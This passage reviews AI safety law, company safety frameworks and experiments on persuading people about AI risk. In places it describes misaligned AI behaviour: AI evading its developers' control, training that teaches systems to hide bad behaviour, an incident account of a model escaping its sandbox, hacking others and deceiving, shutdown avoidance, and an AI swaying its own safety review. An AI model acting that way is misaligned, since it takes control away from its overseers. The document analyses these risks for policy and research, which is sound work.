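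California's SB 53 also uses scale to decide who is covered. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk with a short list. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must involve one of these:

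- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight
- an AI that evades its developer's or user's control

This definition excludes harm that builds up slowly over many incidents, as well as routes to harm that don't fit any of the three descriptions. But the third description is broad enough to cover an AI that escapes control and causes a disaster by a method nobody foresaw, so it leaves some room for an argument from capability.

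New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Revenue is an even rougher guide to danger than computing power, since a small company could build a dangerous model, but a revenue threshold applies the rules to the companies that can most easily afford to comply.

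Audits and fines work best when a company has promised something specific. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test every three months, but would need much more expertise to judge whether its scenarios omit something important. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

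### Should the limit be on capability or on risk?

Older industries usually limit risk itself, while AI companies mostly use capability as a substitute for risk. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of risk limits. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

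The risk from a model can change while its score on a capability test stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups a year want to use a model to make a biological weapon. One in 100 gets past its filters, and 1 in 500 of those succeeds with its help. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.001 per year, or one every 1,000 years. If the number of groups doubles, so does the risk. If instead somebody steals the model and removes the filters, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one attack every ten years.

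The same calculation shows why companies prefer to measure capability. Testers can study how much the model helps and how often people get past the filters, but the number of groups is largely a guess. If one analyst estimates 5 groups and another estimates 500, the first expects an attack every 10,000 years and the second expects one every 100 years. A company that wants to release the model can choose the first estimate. Its calculation will also leave out any group whose plan doesn't resemble the scenario.

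Some companies exclude a danger from their frameworks because the scenarios for it are weak. Cohere's framework excludes the dangers of AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, partly because studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". Google DeepMind responded to similar uncertainty by setting exploratory capability levels for misalignment, which at least give testers specific capabilities to monitor while researchers improve the scenarios.

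Barrett and colleagues suggest that the right approach depends on how far ahead people can see. If people can foresee the possible outcomes, they can list them and assign probabilities. If they can foresee only the next step, they should choose one they can reverse. If they can't foresee even that, they may have to prepare for harmful outcomes without knowing how those would come about. By this reasoning, a company might reasonably use a detailed risk estimate for a familiar kind of cyberattack and a cautious capability limit for an AI that could escape its control.

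Capability thresholds are easy to check only if companies state them precisely and don't change them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether they do unless someone explains the changes.

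Another way to avoid estimating the total risk is to ask how much a new model adds to the existing risk. This makes sense if the same help is freely available elsewhere, because withholding the model would then prevent little harm. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If each one adds 10 percent to the risk from the models already available, and every company considers that small enough, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues report concerns about this "boiling frog" problem. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors ignore the thresholds.

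A company can combine the two kinds of limit by using risk estimates to set its capability thresholds. In the invented example, suppose the company will accept one successful attack every 1,000 years. It can calculate that the model's help must not let more than 1 in 500 groups succeed, then set a lower threshold to allow for error. Testers can check whether a model exceeds the threshold without estimating the number of groups each time. The company would still have to redo the calculation when it learned of more attackers or a weakness in its filters, and the threshold would apply only to this scenario.

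### Do these documents change decisions?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies should be asked for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues summarize his criticism as saying that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe has a reason to stop looking for signs that it isn't. Greenblatt prefers reports that set out the risk, however large or small it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that their own field has long criticized, and that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development. Both sides want developers to gather evidence before judging whether a model is safe, but they disagree about whether requiring a safety argument makes that more likely.

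The frameworks leave the final decision to the companies. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Companies can also change their own rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but dropped this limit in April 2025. Some experts praised the revised framework for its clearer risk categories, while others were worried. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment also divided people. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to admit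 constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow, but warns that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. It praises the new Risk Reports for their transparency, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Even a company that follows its framework may approve a document that nobody there fully understands. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent, and that an AI involved in its own assessment could influence the result. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a system should have to explain the safety case without AI help, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence failed, and list what they don't understand. They designed such tests for RobotCorp but haven't yet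 tried them on anyone.

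## Experiments on which arguments change minds

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk since at least 2016, but few tests compare a failure scenario with an argument from capability. Most compare topics, authors or essays that differ in many ways.

The tests also measure different outcomes. A reader can find an argument convincing, give the danger a higher probability, or support doing something about it, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a reader who already puts the danger at 90 percent may find an argument convincing without changing that number, and one who thinks the danger is remote may still support a safety law because it has few drawbacks.

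### A story against three explanations

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read.

One text was a failure scenario in which AI companies train away each kind of bad behavior they notice, so their systems learn to avoid getting caught. The systems then manage companies' money, propose laws and run military strategy, until people can no longer turn them off. Another text was closer to an argument from capability. It compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The remaining texts explained how AI can pursue a goal too literally and reported that many experts are worried.

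The story scored highest on average for raising both concern and support for federal regulation, and the text about literal goals scored lowest on both. But if all four texts were equally effective, gaps at least this large would appear by chance 18 percent of the time for concern and 40 percent for regulation. Even if the true gaps in concern are as large as those in the sample, Wilson would have needed a little over 200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting them.

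He also had no control text. About 80 percent of the participants said the reading had made them more concerned, but they rated their own change just after reading a warning, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The first 20 participants were his friends and family. Even in a larger sample, readers may have responded more to the story's explanation of how training can teach an AI to hide what it does than to the sequence of events.

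### Ten arguments and a control about music

In 2024, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* tested its arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. A control group read the same introduction as the other participants, followed by a claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

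In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. Estimates averaged about 24 percent, and the real arguments raised them by only about 1.3 percentage points.

The arguments that raised estimates most were that people might use AI to develop other catastrophic technologies, that a group with values others find terrible might get what it wants, and that events might move too fast for anyone to control. The "second species" argument, which compares AI's power over humans to humans' power over other animals, raised them less. It is a nearly pure argument from capability, but none of the other arguments was a failure scenario. Even the one about catastrophic technologies left out which technology and how anyone would come to use it. The polls are therefore relevant to choosing between the two styles, but they didn't compare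 them directly.

The ranking is also unreliable. If the researchers spread 500 people evenly over eleven texts, about 45 read each one, and about 16 of those changed their estimate. Even if none of the texts had any effect, and each change was equally likely to go up or down, there would be about a 70 percent chance that for at least one text, 11 or more of the 16 changes would be upward.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts had summarized the experts' typical estimates as 0.4 to 5 percent, and the median participant already gave 11 percent, so many participants had reason to lower their estimates.

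The control text ranked third for being "compelling", although only two texts did less to raise readers' estimates of the probability of disaster. Some readers may have found it compelling because they agreed that AI will change music. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

Counterarguments seem to have reversed the arguments' effect. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. A message that does well in a one-sided test may therefore do badly in a debate.

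### Four essays and a lecture

In 2016, Scott Alexander ran a much larger experiment on his blog, Slate Star Codex, described in *AI Persuasion Experiment*. Readers got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers with surnames from A to M took one version of the survey and the rest took another. Only one version asked for their opinion before the essay, so about half answered beforehand, which let Alexander check whether doing so affected their later answers.

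Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that reading an essay on AI raised concern about AI risk by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four AI essays raised concern more than the placebo did, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. Scott Alexander had not chosen them to represent different styles of argument, so the result provides little evidence about how well scenarios persuade.

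The participants were readers of his blog, and 60 percent already knew the debate fairly well. They could also usually tell that an essay about AI risk was trying to persuade them, so some of the increase may have been politeness. About 3,600 people took the first survey but only about 2,300 took the second, so the one-month figure could partly reflect who came back.

The experiment shows which premises these readers doubted. Before reading, they gave an average rating of 6.8 out of 10 to the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, 5.7 to the claim that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, and 4.8 to the claim that it would become superintelligent within a year after that. They mostly accepted that a far more capable AI would win but were less sure that anyone would soon build one, a doubt that AI progress since 2016 has made harder to defend.

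In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the hour-long event. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change because the survey offered only seven wide ranges and the median moved up by one.

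People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance. The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to come to a talk about AI killing everyone. Some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The survey also doesn't compare the two styles of argument, since everyone heard the same talk.

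### Does a concrete danger persuade better?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used a stronger design in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

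In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

To measure perceived capability in their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. They realized that this mixed several judgments, so in later experiments they also asked separately about likelihood and impact. Kaplan and Garrick warned against the same confusion between a hazard and a risk. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, but they did not compare a general warning with a scenario for the same catastrophe.

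Campaigners often conclude from such results that concrete dangers persuade better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover.

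Losing a job is more concrete than human extinction, but it is also more familiar, more likely and easier for a voter to do something about. A fair test would keep the harm the same and vary only how specifically the message describes it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who openly want to mobilize the public, also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a scenario works better when people can connect it to something that has happened.

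Focus groups in the summer of 2026 support this idea. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. In July, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment (a "sandbox"), hacked others and engaged in deception. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), listeners no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

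Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, had no control group and gives no figures for the size of the effect. It also compared an incident with an appeal to authority. A message arguing that capable systems tend to find ways out of their sandboxes might have worked as well as the incident. The incident might also have worked because it was real, which an invented scenario would not be.

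#### Stories about one's own life

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, offer a better model for such tests, although their experiments are not about AI risk. Participants worked with an AI program to write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was a cyberattack that disabled satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same topic, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

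The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.36 puts the average participant above about 64 percent of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science cuts feel closer | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Satellite attack feels closer | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| More support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
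| More support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing about their own lives made both dangers feel closer to participants by nearly the same amount, but it clearly changed their policy views only on satellites. The researchers changed their policy questions between the experiments, so the topic may not be the only reason for this difference. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so what the two groups read differed in the events described as well as in format.

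The design is useful because it has two comparison groups. Unrelated writing shows how much of the effect comes from simply using the program, and the expert's story shows how much comes from the topic. An experiment on AI scenarios needs both kinds of comparison.

### What AI researchers make of the arguments

Specialists are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarized the general case for worrying about AI's goals. Another, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, vividly described a near future. The third, by the programmer Bill Joy, warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The baseline was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk.

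Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives." Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, so the survey could have detected only large differences.

This study tested both Russell's argument and Aschenbrenner's scenario on experts, so it comes close to comparing the two styles. But Aschenbrenner's text also relies on extrapolating trends, which some readers attacked. One objected that trends "cannot be used to predict the future", and another complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Participants found Russell's text the most plausible, which could be due to his argument, style or reputation.

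Field took the statements from common objections in the researcher Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts, which began in 2022. Gates had found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. This finding is useful for choosing a reading list, but it doesn't show that the preferred material changes anyone's mind.

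In Field's survey, 63 percent of specialists had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is the general argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and stay switched on. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think that people had overstated the risks. But people who already worry are more likely to read about the idea, so this doesn't show that learning it makes people worry.

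### Months of argument

A short text may not be enough to change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 by bringing together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. It gave them incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Karger et al. (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the participants exchanged millions of words and disagreed most about AI.

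Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people more freely look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect anyone to check their forecasts soon.

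A follow-up in 2023 put 11 people who were worried about AI together with 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, give the median answers:

| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
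| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | year 2450 | year 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the drop from 25 to 20 percent was only partly due to the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing political and public attention to AI. The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The participants also joined because they disagreed strongly, which makes them harder to persuade than most people.

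#### The cruxes

The project mainly aimed to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

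In one example of a useful crux, a skeptic starts with an estimate of 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be alarming. An alarming answer would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.41 percent. Either answer would change the estimate a lot relative to where it started but leave it far from 25 percent.

The two sides also had different cruxes. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI share human goals, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic growth and most measures of AI progress were not strong cruxes for either side. Their remaining disagreements were about:

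- how long AI will take to far surpass people at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond

Both sides already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about the other premises of the argument from capability (conflicting goals and inadequate defenses) and about how quickly AI would go from capable to overwhelming.

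Participants also disagreed about which kinds of argument deserve weight. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted that multi-step theoretical arguments help with forecasting, but said they would change their estimates if real demonstrations confirmed the theory. A better story may be no more useful to them than a better general argument. An incident like the one that impressed the focus groups in 2026 is closer to what they asked for, and it would be worth asking the same skeptics what they made of it.

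Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and much less over values or present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, gave three separate arguments that the risks are manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, combined all his premises into one argument that nobody can control a superintelligence forever. A single bad premise can therefore do more damage to Yampolskiy's case than to LeCun's, because refuting one of LeCun's arguments leaves the other two intact.

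Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.85 and 5.47. They analyzed public statements and didn't measure whether those statements persuaded anybody.

Scientists also commonly change their minds slowly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the researchers who had worked with their opponents reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and for 41 percent the answer was complicated.

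### Stories and statistics in health messages

Health researchers have compared stories with statistics for decades, and their results conflict. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* cites reviews in which stories were more persuasive, but also an experiment and a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which statistics were.

Some of the conflict may come from the medium. A meta-analysis described in *Vaccine communication* found that stories had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories significantly influenced attitudes and behavior, while printed ones did not. Nearly all the AI experiments described above used text, so they may underestimate the effect a film could have.

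The topic also affects which kind of evidence is more persuasive. *Narrative visualizations* cites another meta-analysis, by Freling and others, in which anecdotes tended to be more persuasive than statistics when a threat was serious or a decision was personal. But according to *How to Communicate Food Safety after Radiological Contamination*, people find numbers more useful for abstract, complex or distant threats. An AI catastrophe would be extremely serious but also seems abstract and distant to many people, so the first finding favors anecdotes and the second favors numbers.

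Combining a story with statistics sometimes helps. In one experiment on human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, a message with both made people feel more at risk than a story or statistics alone. But in a Japanese trial reported in *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, adding a patient's or mother's story to statistics about the HPV vaccine made no significant difference, though all the messages worked better than no message.

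Bad news may also influence people more than good news. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, participants read about vitamin B-12 injections. A story of failed treatment led them to discount the accompanying statistics, while a success story made no difference. If this holds for AI, one vivid account of a failure could outweigh a long record of safe use, and a reassuring story would do little to offset it.

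These findings apply only loosely to safety arguments. Unlike statistics on how often something has happened, an argument from capability concerns something that may never have happened. Takeover scenarios are also invented, while patients' stories are usually true. The health studies are therefore better evidence about format, such as whether to use video or print, than about whether to describe a specific way disaster could happen.

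### Convincing, likely and worth acting on

The music text in the polls shows that people can call an argument compelling even when it gives them almost no reason to expect a disaster. Researchers who ask only which message is most convincing may therefore choose one that doesn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised perceived risk the most, while a hopeful one raised support for regulation the most. The hopeful message also made people think regulation would work better. A warning that makes disaster seem likely but unavoidable could reduce people's willingness to act.

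Some people support precautions at almost any level of worry. In July 2026, Engagious found that participants backed all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In Field's survey, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

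One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. An advocate who wants skeptics like these to support stricter testing can skip the argument over probability and discuss whether the tests would work.

At Harvard, agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of about two people. Agreement was already so high that the survey could not have detected much of an increase. To test support for action, a survey needs to ask about policies that people disagree on, or about what people would give up to get a policy they support.

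### A direct test of the two styles

A story usually names a route to disaster and also describes it vividly. To find out which of these matters, researchers could write four kinds of text about the same harm:

| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| No route named | A system that outperforms people at research and strategy would find some way to take control. | A beginner who expects to win slowly realizes that a chess master has left him no good moves. The text then makes the same claim about AI. |
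| Route named | Five numbered steps lead from a stolen copy of a model to a loss of control. | A short story takes a few characters through the same five steps. |

A fifth group would read something unrelated. Several authors should write a text of each kind, all of the same length, so that the result doesn't depend on one writer's skill. With 400 people in each group, the researchers could compare 800 who read about a route with 800 who didn't. They would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which is less than half the effect personal stories had on closeness in the As-If Machine experiments.

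All participants would rate the text and estimate the chance of the harm happening by any route, not just the one in the story. Otherwise the conjunction fallacy could affect one group's answers more than another's. Half the participants would also give an estimate before reading, as Alexander's participants did. To measure support for action, the researchers could let people donate part of their payment to a group working on AI safety. A second survey a month later would measure which effects lasted.

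Some participants should then read a rebuttal explaining that better security would prevent anyone from stealing the model. Readers of the five steps should lower their estimates more than readers of the general argument, which doesn't depend on theft. A rebuttal of a premise that both arguments share, such as the claim that nobody would notice in time, should affect both groups. If the general argument stays more persuasive after the first rebuttal, it may be the better choice for a long debate, even if the five steps are more persuasive at first.

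Repeating this with specialists would be difficult. About 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, so filling five groups of 400 would require about 20,000 invitations. Researchers might have to use only the two plain texts and the unrelated one, and accept that they could miss small effects.

Measuring which arguments change minds doesn't show whether people's beliefs become more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers could collect 40 old warnings about chemical plants, bridges and medicines, half of which came true. They could write each warning both as a list of failure scenarios and as an argument from capability, removing names so that participants wouldn't know the outcome. They could then compare how often readers of each version correctly distinguished real dangers from false alarms.
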